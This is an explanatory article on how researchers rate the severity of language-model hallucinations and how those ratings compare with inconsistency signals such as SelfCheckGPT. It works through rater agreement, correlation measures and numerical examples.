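# Hallucination severity and internal inconsistency in language models

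## Severity ratings, inconsistency measures and how they are compared

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its answers sometimes contain hallucinations, which are statements that are false or that the document under discussion does not support. These statements read as fluently as the rest of the answer. They range from trivial errors, like a wrong middle initial, to ones that could change a patient's treatment, so several research groups have asked people to rate how severe they are.

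Other researchers look for signs of hallucination in the model itself. A model that lacks a fact will often give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, so a simple check is to ask several times and see whether the answers agree. Worse hallucinations may also produce more disagreement. Testing this requires comparing a human severity rating with an inconsistency score computed from the model, and neither measure has a single agreed definition.

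### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is model output that reads as if it were true but is false or unsupported by its source. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes factual errors, which conflict with real-world facts, from unfaithful statements, which depart from a particular source, such as an article the model had to summarise. It divides unfaithful statements into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives it as 2021. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as a remark, which may well be true, that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine.

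An answer can be right about the world and still count as a hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but one who works on general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues want every test to specify in advance what it treats as the truth, how much of that truth the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those rules.

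Published work does not agree on what "hallucination" means. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues reviewed 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, all from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. The term covered any factual error in 40% of the papers, only confident or plausible errors in 35%, output unfaithful to a source in 21%, and output that contradicts itself in 4%. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. All but one thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and four reported having done so in their own work.

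Whether to count answers in which the model admits doubt affects results. Kim and colleagues would exclude them, reasoning that the admission warns the reader. They ran seven detectors that rely on uncertainty. The detectors gave their highest average score, 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, to questions that the model never got right but on which it admitted doubt under at least one phrasing. Errors that the model made without admitting doubt averaged 0.54 or 0.43, depending on whether some rewording of the question could correct them. Scores varied a good deal between detectors, so these gaps are rough. Still, a detector can look useful by flagging answers that already carry a warning.

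Even with a fixed definition of hallucination, a yes-or-no label does not record how serious each error is. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors check notes that a model had written from transcripts of primary-care consultations. Two doctors read each sentence and marked it as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it. Of 12,999 sentences, they marked 191 (1.47%). They classed 84 of these as major, meaning that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected, and the other 107 as minor. One revised prompt produced slightly more hallucinations than the original, most of them minor, but fewer omissions, so a count of hallucinations alone would have made the revision look worse.

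### Extent, likely harm and misplaced confidence

"Severity" has at least three senses in this literature, and they can come apart.

Extent is how much of the output is wrong. A rater might estimate the share of false sentences, or judge how far an error spreads through the answer. The rubric in *Beyond Seeing* (2026), a work on models that describe images, ranges from a localised slip that leaves the main scene intact to an error about a central object or action that substantially changes the answer. Ratings on this rubric therefore depend on how central an error is as well as how much of the output is wrong.

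Likely harm is the harm that could follow if somebody relied on the error. The major and minor grades of Asgari and colleagues are ratings of this kind. Likely harm need not match the extent of the error, since one wrong digit in a drug dose could be fatal while an invented paragraph about a patient's holiday may do nothing. Harm also depends on whether anyone notices the error. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapted a method of risk analysis to clinical summaries written by a model. Reviewers score occurrence, severity and detectability on separate five-point scales, so a dangerous error keeps its high severity score even if any pharmacist would catch it.

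Misplaced confidence is how firmly the output asserts something it has no basis for. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, point out that the usual categories give the same label to a hedged error that a reader discounts and a confident one that the reader acts on. They asked 193 people to judge chatbot answers after a session meant to provoke hallucinations. On a scale from −1 to 1, factual accuracy averaged 0.34 and honesty of presentation only 0.09. Nobody checked the answers against the facts, so these scores are impressions, but the participants evidently distinguished wrong answers from misleading presentation. *Tone Matters* (2026) measures misplaced confidence on a five-point scale of how confident and specific the unsupported content is. An OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, assigns the ratings instead of a human.

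When raters give one overall grade, they probably mix the three senses of severity. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that human annotations correlate strongly with a severity score for the whole response, and suggests that counts of false claims may match people's sense of harm and trust less well. A study that reports "severity" may therefore have measured any of the three senses, or a blend.

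### How a model produces an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt and everything written so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

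p(answer | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Because each token is drawn at random, the same prompt can lead to different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. When it is near zero, the software almost always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs produce similar answers. Inconsistency scores therefore depend partly on the temperature the experimenter chooses.

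In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation of such errors starts with training, which adjusts the model until its probabilities fit a large body of text. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but nothing about a person's name reveals their birthday. If the training text never mentions that birthday, it gives no reason to favour one date over the other 364, and the best-fitting model spreads its probability over many dates. In the extreme case, where the model gives all 365 dates equal probability, three samples would all differ about 99% of the time, and each would have a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

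Some theory links missing facts to errors. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from that training should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. *Innovation* (2026) restates an earlier theorem with a similar conclusion. If true statements are rare among plausible ones, no unseen statement is more likely to be true than another, and the model is calibrated, so that its probabilities match real frequencies, then its hallucination rate roughly equals the "missing mass", the probability of meeting a fact that was absent from the training text. Both results concern how often a model errs, and neither covers how much its answers to a particular question vary or how severe its errors are.

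Further training does not necessarily teach the model to abstain. Most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who optimise for these tests therefore reward guessing. The guesses also tend to be specific, such as an exact date when "sometime in autumn" would have been safer.

A model that doesn't know an answer won't always give widely varying answers, though. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1, but the model answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. If the training text repeats a myth, the model may put most of its probability on a single false answer, producing a persistent error, one that it repeats across samples or rewordings.

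### Signals computed from the model

An internal signal is any quantity that researchers compute from the model alone, without looking up facts. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, sort the methods into families based on token probabilities, consistency across outputs, internal states, and self-evaluation, in which the model grades its own answer. It helps to divide the consistency methods further by whether the prompt stays the same.

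To measure disagreement among samples, researchers give the model the same prompt several times and compute an inconsistency score that rises as the answers diverge. The main difficulty is that answers can differ in wording but mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It is Paris". Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring their spread.

Disagreement across prompts comes from rewording the question or changing the instructions. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) treats this instability as a harm in itself, because conflicting answers confuse people and let them pick whichever one suits them. Kim and colleagues also reword each question 30 times, but they check every reply against the known correct answer. Their procedure is therefore a way of labelling errors rather than an internal signal, and it works only on questions whose answers are already known.

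Measures based on token probability need only one answer from the model. A simple version averages the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it produced. Entropy also takes account of the tokens it could have produced. At each step it is −Σ p log p over all possible next tokens, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads. Multiplying token probabilities gives longer answers lower scores. Ten tokens at probability 0.9 each multiply to 0.35, and fifty multiply to 0.005, though the model was equally sure at every step. Averaging removes the crudest part of this effect, but *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still describes such measures as length-biased. It adds that they cannot separate a model's ignorance from a question that allows many answers. For example, a request for the name of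 any river should produce high entropy in a model that knows hundreds.

Activations are the numbers that pass between a model's layers while it processes text. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier or regression, to predict whether an output is a hallucination, or how severe the hallucination is, from these activations. Training requires examples labelled using outside facts, but the trained probe takes only the model's activations as input.

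None of these quantities measures truth. Müller and colleagues point out that consistency methods detect inconsistency, which is a proxy for error, and so miss errors that a model makes consistently.

### Agreement between raters

Comparing a signal with human ratings requires first knowing whether the raters agree with each other. Raw agreement is misleading when hallucinations are rare. If two reviewers of the clinical notes had each flagged 1.47% of sentences at random, they would have agreed on 97% of sentences, nearly always because neither had flagged the sentence.

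Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Suppose two raters read 100 sentences and each flags ten, but only five of the flags coincide. They agree on 90 sentences, and chance alone would give 82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, but it allows for more than two raters and for missing ratings, and on a graded scale it can count small disagreements as less serious than large ones. Kappa can also compare two labelling procedures. Kim and colleagues found that labels based on about ten rewordings matched labels based on thirty with a kappa of roughly 0.8.

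Low agreement limits everything downstream. If the ratings are noisy, even a signal that tracked true severity exactly would correlate with them imperfectly.

### Five passages, scored by people and by the model

Suppose people have rated hallucination severity in five passages from 0 to 1, and each passage also has an inconsistency score from repeated sampling.

| Passage | Human severity | Inconsistency | Severity rank | Inconsistency rank |
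|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.3 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.6 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 4 |

Five passages make ten pairs. The inconsistency score orders eight of these pairs the same way as the human ratings and reverses the other two (B and C, D and E).

Rank correlation, in Spearman's version, uses only the order. With d for the difference between a passage's two ranks and n for the number of passages, and with no ties,

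ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Four passages are out by one rank, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Eight of the ten pairs are also in the right order, but this is a coincidence, because ρ is not calculated by counting pairs. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means neither tends overall to rise with the other.

Pearson correlation uses the values themselves and measures how close the points lie to a straight line. It divides the covariance of the two scores by the product of their standard deviations, which gives 0.84 for these passages. A signal that rose steeply at first and then more slowly could have a perfect rank correlation but a lower Pearson correlation. A single extreme passage can also change the Pearson correlation substantially.

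R-squared measures how well a set of predictions accounts for the variation in severity:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean severity).

R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions only as good as giving every passage the mean severity, and negative for worse ones. On the five passages, the best straight line from inconsistency to severity has an R² of 0.70, which is the square of the Pearson correlation. Using the raw inconsistency scores as predictions, without rescaling, would lower R² to 0.40, even though the passages stay in the same order. Unlike correlation, R² penalises a score for being on the wrong scale.

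Many studies have only yes-or-no labels and usually report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random hallucination above a random sound output, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. If passages with severity of at least 0.5 count as hallucinations, C, D and E are each compared with A and B, which makes six comparisons. The detector gets only C against B wrong, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. If any severity above 0 counts instead, the AUC rises to 1 because A has the lowest score, although the order of the other four passages is still wrong in two places. A study can therefore report a high AUC without having tested whether scores rise with severity.

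AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, suits rare hallucinations better. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are hallucinations, and recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold for flagging is lowered. The chance level of AUC-PR is the share of items that count as hallucinations, so it varies between datasets. It is 0.6 for the five passages with the line at 0.5, and about 0.015 for the sentences of the clinical notes. An AUC-PR of 0.3 would therefore be worse than chance on the passages but much better than chance on the clinical notes.

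Because hallucinations are rare, a detector that catches most of them can still raise far more false alarms than correct ones. If a detector caught 90% of the hallucinated sentences in those notes and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound ones, it would raise about 172 correct alarms and 1,281 false ones.

### A high correlation with the worst cases missed

In the table, E is the worst passage, but D has the highest inconsistency score. A reviewer who had time to check only one passage and chose it by score would check D and leave E uncorrected, even though the rank correlation is 0.8.

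In larger samples, a high rank correlation can hide worse failures. If a signal ranks 100 passages perfectly except that the most severe one gets the lowest inconsistency score, perhaps because the model repeated the same false answer every time, the rank correlation is still 0.94. If the five most severe passages get the lowest scores, it is still 0.71, which many readers would consider a strong result. The correlation stays high because it averages over the whole range of severity, and most of that range may consist of small errors. The share of severe cases that a signal flags at the cut-off in use is therefore needed to judge whether it protects against the worst hallucinations.

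## How people rate the severity of a hallucination

Raters may disagree about which hallucinations are worst if they use different scales. A wrong drug dose, for instance, rates low on extent but can rate high on harm. A signal that tracks one scale may not track the other, so a correlation with "severity" is hard to interpret without the raters' instructions.

### Extent in biographies and translations

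In *SELFCHECKGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) studied Wikipedia-style passages that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote about 238 people. They sampled these people from the longest fifth of the articles in WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies, to avoid very obscure subjects. Annotators gave each of the 1,908 sentences, about eight per passage, one of three labels.

| Label | Score | Definition | Sentences |
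|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0 | The information is accurate | 516 (27.0%) |
| Minor inaccurate | 0.5 | Some of the information is false, but the sentence is related to the topic | 631 (33.1%) |
| Major inaccurate | 1 | The whole sentence is hallucinated and unrelated to the topic | 761 (39.9%) |

The labels don't reflect the consequences of a false claim. For example, a sentence that gets a politician's party right but includes an invented conviction for fraud counts as minor, because it is only partly false and stays on topic.

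The definition of "major" also combines two conditions, that a sentence is wholly false and that it is off topic, and a sentence can meet one without the other. If GPT-3 gives a real footballer an invented childhood in Brazil, the sentence is wholly false but still about the footballer, so it could be rated major or minor. Annotators probably didn't all rate such cases the same way.

A passage's score is the average of its sentence scores. Many passages score exactly 1, meaning that GPT-3 made up the person's whole life. Passages with the same lower score can differ in ways a reader would care about. A passage with a small error in every sentence scores 0.5, and so does one that is half accurate and half entirely made up.

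Nearly three quarters of the sentences in the GPT-3 dataset contain an error, compared with 1.47% in the clinical notes that Asgari and colleagues studied. The tasks differed, since GPT-3 wrote from memory and the clinical model had a transcript. GPT-3 is also several generations old, so its error rates are not evidence about current models. The dataset is still useful for comparing signals with severity because its passages range from mostly accurate to wholly invented.

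Translation allows a more mechanical measure of extent, the number of words that have no basis in the original. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) used this measure on translations by NLLB-200, a multilingual model from Meta, in 18 translation directions. Most were between English and another language, ranging from German and Mandarin to Kashmiri and Yoruba.

Their annotators first had to separate hallucinations from ordinary mistranslations. For each wrong word in the translation, they looked for a word in the original that it might correspond to. They then asked whether the two words belong to a common category of meaning, whether their meanings are connected in some way, and whether there is a reasonable theory of how one led to the other. The wrong word counted as a hallucination only if all three answers were no. Translating the German word for "dog" as "cat" would be a mistranslation,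 because both are animals, while "invoice" would probably be a hallucination.

The grade then depends on how many words are hallucinated:

- word-level, for one or two words
- partial, for at least three words but not all of them
- full, for every word except perhaps one or two

In one of their examples, an English sentence describes a player who had two goals and two assists in a win over the Atlanta Thrashers, an ice hockey team. The Chinese translation has him winning two awards in a game in Atlanta, then adds that he did not receive any awards. The annotators marked only the added clause as hallucinated and graded the translation a partial hallucination. In another example, a German fragment about checked documents was translated as "It's just that I'm not sure what I'm saying", which is a full hallucination.

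Counting words makes the grades easy to apply, but it leaves out some serious errors. A dose of 50 mg in place of 5 mg would probably count as a mistranslation under the three questions, since both are numbers, and so get no hallucination grade. The grades also depend on sentence length, so three hallucinated words are a partial hallucination in a twenty-word sentence but a full one in a four-word sentence.

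Two professional translators per language did the annotation, after passing a test that linguists had prepared. They set aside translations that were garbled or in the wrong language. Dale and colleagues reason that readers can see at once that such text is bad but can trust a fluent hallucination, so their scale of extent applies only to text that might mislead someone.

Hallucinations are rare in ordinary translations, so Dale and colleagues supplemented random sampling with translations that existing detectors rated as suspicious. One of these detectors used the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words. This gave them enough hallucinations to study, but it creates a problem for anyone who later tests such detectors on the data. Hallucinations that the model produced with high probability are harder to find this way, so the dataset may contain too few of them.

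### Likely harm

Raters can judge the extent of a hallucination by checking the output against a reference text, but to judge its harm they have to know what the error would lead to. Asgari and colleagues relied on doctors, who classed 44% of the hallucinated sentences in the clinical notes as major. The doctors could class a sentence as major because of a single word, and could rate an entirely invented sentence as less serious.

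Ratings like these take a lot of work. The doctors read about 155 sentences for each major error they found. At that rate, a study that wanted several hundred major hallucinations, enough to see whether a signal catches the worst of them, would need ratings for tens of thousands of sentences. This may be one reason the best-known graded data measure extent.

Another approach grades the question before any model has answered it. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* tests models that answer questions about images, and its 2,170 questions each carry a risk level from 1 to 5 for the potential harm of a wrong answer. Asking for the colour of a car is level 1. To combine scores over many questions, the study weights each hallucination score M by the risk level r of its question:

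risk-weighted score = Σ(r × M) / Σr.

Suppose a test has one question at level 1 and one at level 5, and the model hallucinates on one of them. The unweighted rate is 0.5 either way. The weighted score is 1/6 (0.17) if the model fails on the harmless question and 5/6 (0.83) if it fails on the risky one.

This takes much less expert work than grading every answer, because each question needs only one risk level, however many models are tested. But it doesn't separate bad answers from worse ones to the same question. If a scan shows a 1 mm tumour, answers of 3 mm and 30 mm get the same risk level, although a doctor might act very differently on them. The levels are therefore a proxy for ratings of how harmful each error is.

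### Misplaced confidence

Some schemes use confidence to decide whether an answer counts as a hallucination at all. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect hallucinations in Arabic answers. One of its two datasets, HalluScore, has 14,059 answers from 17 models to the same 827 questions. Two annotators marked an answer as a hallucination if it presented an unsupported or fabricated claim as fact. If a wrong answer came with hesitation or an admission of ignorance, they treated it as an error instead.

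The result is a yes-or-no label, so all confident falsehoods count the same. One sample question is when the Syrian poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University. He graduated in 1945, but from the University of Damascus. A model's answer, "In the year 1945", is labeled "hallucinated" because it leaves the wrong university uncorrected. An answer that also got the year and his profession wrong would have the same label.

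The competition's second dataset, HalluTruthQA, uses a different criterion. Annotators read the complete answer and marked it as hallucinated if it contained at least one false, unsupported or misleading claim. An answer with the right conclusion but a wrong verse number therefore counts as hallucinated. Longer answers contain more claims, any of which could cause the answer to be marked as hallucinated.

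*Tone Matters* grades confidence on a scale. Its authors generated 600 images that each lack a particular detail, such as the name on a badge or the time on a watch, and then asked models for that detail. Because the detail is not there to be read, any specific answer is a fabrication. The rubric has five levels:

| Score | What the model does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses to give the missing detail |
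| 2 | Describes the scene or object without giving the detail |
| 3 | Offers a partial, vague or hedged guess |
| 4 | States one specific value with confidence |
| 5 | Gives an elaborate or structured fabrication |

When asked politely to transcribe the time from an unreadable watch, one model mentioned the glare and said the watch seemed to show approximately 3:13. When a harsher prompt forbade it to refuse, it said the time was 3:13. By the rubric's wording, the severity score rises from 3 to 4, even though the invented time is the same. The scale doesn't account for consequences, so an invented time and an invented label on a medicine bottle would be rated alike.

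GPT-4o-mini assigned these scores without seeing the image. It read only the prompt, the response and a note that the detail was missing. Human annotators decided only whether each response was a hallucination, and they did not count appropriate uncertainty as one. The two methods can disagree about hedged guesses, which the rubric places above its two safe levels. *Tone Matters* reports that people checked the judge's scores for consistency, but not how often they agreed with them, so it is unclear how accurately the scores reflect human ratings of severity.

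Averages on this scale can also be misleading, because levels 1 and 2 are not hallucinations. A model that refuses half the time and produces an elaborate fabrication the other half averages 3, the same as a model that always offers a hedged guess. Relying on the first model would be much riskier than its average suggests.

The System Hallucination Scale, from Müller and colleagues, asks users for their own impression after a conversation. It consists of ten statements in five pairs, covering factual accuracy, sources, logic, deceptive presentation and response to correction. Each pair has a favourable statement and an unfavourable one, and users rate both from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The score for a pair is

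(favourable rating − unfavourable rating) / 4,

which runs from −1 to 1, and the overall score is the average of the five.

One statement about deceptive presentation is that false information was easy to recognise, and the other is that the model presented it confidently and misleadingly. A user who disagrees with the first (−1) and strongly agrees with the second (+2) gives the model a score of (−1 − 2)/4, or −0.75. A user who agrees equally with both gives it a score of 0, and Müller and colleagues use a separate indicator for such mixed answers. Mixed answers were more common for deceptive presentation than for logic, so people seem to find it hard to judge whether they could have spotted a falsehood.

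Each participant spent 15 minutes with each of two chatbots, for a total of 386 evaluations. They asked at least three questions whose answers they knew or could check, and at least three trick questions about things like invented people and impossible events. Users agreed that the chatbot had presented false information in a confident and misleading way in 43.8% of evaluations, but that it frequently produced false information in only 22.8%. Part of the gap may come from the wording, because a single confident falsehood can justify agreeing with the first statement but not the second.

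The correlation of 0.54 between the two scores is better evidence that users separate accuracy from presentation. The scores share about 29% of their variance, even though the same person gave both ratings minutes apart, which tends to raise correlations.

The scale is of limited use for evaluating internal signals. Its scores describe a whole conversation, so nobody can match them to a particular sentence, and users cannot report errors they don't notice. Müller and colleagues also have not compared the scores with an objective measure of hallucination. They propose a study to do this, with at least 200 logged conversations, expert checks of each factual claim, and two internal signals (semantic entropy and disagreement among samples) computed on the same transcripts. They say the scale needs to be renamed or restructured if the correlation between its overall score and factual precision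 is less than 0.20.

### A single grade for the whole answer

A researcher can ask for a single grade and let the rater decide what counts as severe. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing* compares four automatic scores with human annotations of the same answers. In one, a GPT model grades the entire response from 0 to 10. Another is a yes-or-no judgment, and the remaining two split the response into separate claims and count or grade the unsupported ones.

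| Automatic score | Rank correlation with human annotations | The same, weighted by risk |
|---|---|---|
| Grade for the whole response | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Yes-or-no decision | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Share of unsupported claims, by fixed rules | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Average severity of claims, by a GPT model | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The study concludes that people judge severity by an overall impression and take the risk of the question into account. The figures fit the first conclusion but don't rule out other explanations. For example, splitting an answer into claims is error-prone, and a score based on badly split claims would match people's ratings poorly even if people did count claims.

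The human annotations also appear to be yes-or-no labels, because the Pearson and rank correlations between annotators are identical for every model, as they must be when both variables take only two values. If the labels are yes-or-no, the whole-response grade predicts whether people call an answer a hallucination, not how severe they think it is. Its lead over the plain yes-or-no decision, 0.54 against 0.52, is too small to show that people judge hallucinations by degree.

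### How far raters agree

Agreement varies widely between these schemes.

| Data | What the raters decided | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 biographies, Manakul and colleagues | Accurate or not | 0.748 |
| GPT-3 biographies, Manakul and colleagues | Accurate, minor or major | 0.595 |
| HalluScore, Alansari and colleagues | Hallucinated or not | 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the model |
| HalluTruthQA, Alansari and colleagues | Hallucinated or not | 0.92 |
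| HalluTruthQA, Alansari and colleagues | Broad type of hallucination | 0.86 |
| HalluTruthQA, Alansari and colleagues | Detailed type of hallucination | 0.80 |
| Answers about images, *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing* | Apparently, hallucinated or not | 0.55 to 0.73, depending on the model |

The Arabic figures are high partly because the annotators had little to look up. They compared each answer with a verified one, and for HalluScore they also had supporting evidence and an explicit rule for hedged answers. They did not have to judge how bad an error was, so the figures do not show that people would agree equally well on severity.

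Agreement drops when the categories become finer, and in the biographies most of the disagreement appears to be about severity. Two annotators labelled 201 of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.595 for the three labels and 0.748 for whether a sentence was accurate at all. If both used the labels about as often as they occur in the full dataset, these values correspond to agreement on roughly 73% and 90% of sentences. The annotators would then have disagreed on about 54 sentences, and on about 34 of those they both saw an error but differed over whether it was minor or major.

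Basic kappa gives a disagreement between "minor" and "major" the same weight as one between "accurate" and "major", so ordinal Krippendorff's alpha would suit these grades better.

When the two labels for a sentence differed, Manakul and colleagues kept the worse one. This is a cautious rule for finding errors, but it can only raise severity. It did not affect the 1,707 sentences with only one annotator, so a borderline sentence was more likely to be labeled major if two people had read it.

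Müller and colleagues do not report agreement between raters for the System Hallucination Scale. They argue that it would not make sense to, because each user reports an impression of their own conversation and an observer could only report a different impression. They instead report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87, above the usual benchmark of 0.80 for good reliability. Cronbach's alpha, which is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha, measures how closely answers to a questionnaire's items vary together. The researchers note that their trick questions widened the range of answers, which tends to raise Cronbach's alpha, so ordinary use might produce a lower value.

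### How disagreement limits a correlation

A simple model shows how much noisy ratings lower a correlation. Suppose each rating is the true severity plus a random error, and that two raters make errors of the same typical size, independently of each other. The correlation between the two raters then equals the share of the variance in their ratings that comes from true severity. Statisticians call this share the reliability of the ratings. A signal has a reliability too, because an inconsistency score based on a few samples would come out differently with new samples. The correlation that a study observes is, on average,

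observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of signal).

In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing*, the correlations between annotators range from 0.56 to 0.73, depending on which model wrote the answers. If these are treated as the reliability of a single annotator's scores, the highest correlation any signal could be expected to reach with those scores is the square root of the reliability, or 0.75 to 0.85, even if the signal measured true severity exactly. The maximum expected R² is the reliability itself, so a probe that predicted true severity perfectly would score only 0.56 on the least reliable labels.

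Measurement error reduces the correlation in the same proportion when a signal tracks severity less than perfectly. With ratings of reliability 0.56 and a signal of reliability 0.8, a true correlation of 0.7 would appear as about 0.47. A reader might conclude that the signal is weak, when much of the weakness comes from measurement error.

The same problem affects AUC. Annotators agreed about accuracy 90% of the time on the biographies, as we would expect if each mislabelled about 5% of sentences at random. A detector that classified every sentence correctly would then have an AUC of about 0.92 against one annotator's labels. Differences between detectors near that level could come from noise in the labels.

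More raters help. If the correlation between two raters is r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Three raters with a correlation of 0.56 would have a joint reliability of 0.79, which raises the ceiling from 0.75 to 0.89. Averaging over sentences also helps, so scores for whole biographies should be steadier than scores for single sentences. But it does not correct for an annotator who is consistently strict or lenient, because that habit affects every sentence they read in a passage.

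These calculations all assume that raters make independent mistakes. Raters who share a false belief will agree with each other, which makes the reliability look high. If the model repeats the same falsehood as a persistent error, the raters will score that answer as accurate and its inconsistency score will be low, so the undetected error improves the correlation.

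## Repeated answers compared with human severity ratings

Manakul and colleagues collected their ratings of GPT-3's biographies to test SelfCheckGPT, a detector that compares a model's answer with further answers to the same prompt. Their study is the most direct comparison of graded human ratings with an inconsistency score. GPT-3's answers were less consistent when raters found more of a biography wrong, with a Pearson correlation of up to 0.78 between the score and the ratings. Whether this older result applies to newer models depends on later tests.

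### How SelfCheckGPT scores a passage

GPT-3 wrote each biography once at temperature 0 to produce the main answer, then 20 more times from the same prompt at temperature 1 so that the samples could differ. Manakul and colleagues compared each of the 1,908 sentences in the main answers with all 20 samples for the same biography. In most versions of the method, a sentence scores near 0 if it is consistent with the samples and near 1 if it isn't. A passage's score is the average of its sentence scores.

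SelfCheckGPT has five versions, which differ in how they compare a sentence with a sample. The NLI version uses a small model trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. This model, DeBERTa, reads the sample and the sentence and produces a number for each verdict. With z_e for support (entailment) and z_c for contradiction, the score against one sample is

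P(contradict) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c)),

and the sentence's score is the average over the N samples:

S_NLI = (1/N) × Σ P(contradict).

The prompt version asks a large language model whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and any other reply as 0.5. With x_n for the result on sample n, the score is

S_prompt = (1/N) × Σ x_n,

which is essentially the share of samples that fail to support the sentence.

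The other three versions are:

- **BERTScore**, a measure of how similar two sentences are. For each sample, this version finds the sentence most similar to the one under test. The score is 1 minus the average of these similarities.
- **Question answering.** One model writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence. Another answers them from the main answer and then from each sample. The score rises with the share of answers that don't match, and questions that a sample cannot answer count for less.
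- **Word counts.** This version counts how often each word occurs in the main answer and the samples together, and scores a sentence by its rarest word. The 21 texts about one person contain roughly 3,900 tokens. A word that occurs only once among them scores −log(1/3,900), or 8.3, while one that occurs 21 times scores 5.2. Unlike the others, this score has no upper limit of 1.

### One sentence worked by hand

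*FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) includes the scores for GPT-3's biography of Kenan Hasagić, a Bosnian goalkeeper. One sentence says he has represented Bosnia and Herzegovina and made his international debut in 2011. He did play for the country, but his debut was in February 2003. The prompt version, with a newer model as the judge, gave this sentence 0.9, the score that eighteen "no" and two "yes" answers would produce.

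To see how the NLI version differs, suppose there are only three samples, with made-up values for z_e and z_c:

| What the sample says | z_e | z_c | NLI version | Prompt version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He made his debut in 2009 | −1 | 3 | 0.98 | 1 ("no") |
| He made his debut in 2011 | 2 | −2 | 0.02 | 0 ("yes") |
| Nothing about his international career | −2 | −1 | 0.73 | 1 ("no") |
| Average | | | 0.58 | 0.67 |

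The two versions treat the silent sample differently. DeBERTa would probably classify it as neither supporting nor contradicting the sentence, but the formula leaves out that class. The score then depends on whether DeBERTa rates support or contradiction as slightly more likely, even though it rates both as unlikely. If z_e and z_c were swapped, the score for this sample would fall from 0.73 to 0.27. The prompt version counts the silent sample as not supporting the sentence.

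If every sample had given 2011, both versions would have scored the sentence close to 0, even though the date is wrong.

### The correlations with human ratings

Manakul and colleagues compared the passage scores with the human ratings of all 238 biographies. They also tested scores that require no samples, calculated from the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to its own tokens.

| Score | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
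|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's average token log-probability | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| GPT-3's least likely token in each sentence, averaged | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| SelfCheckGPT, question answering | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| SelfCheckGPT, rarest word | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt | 0.78 | 0.78 |

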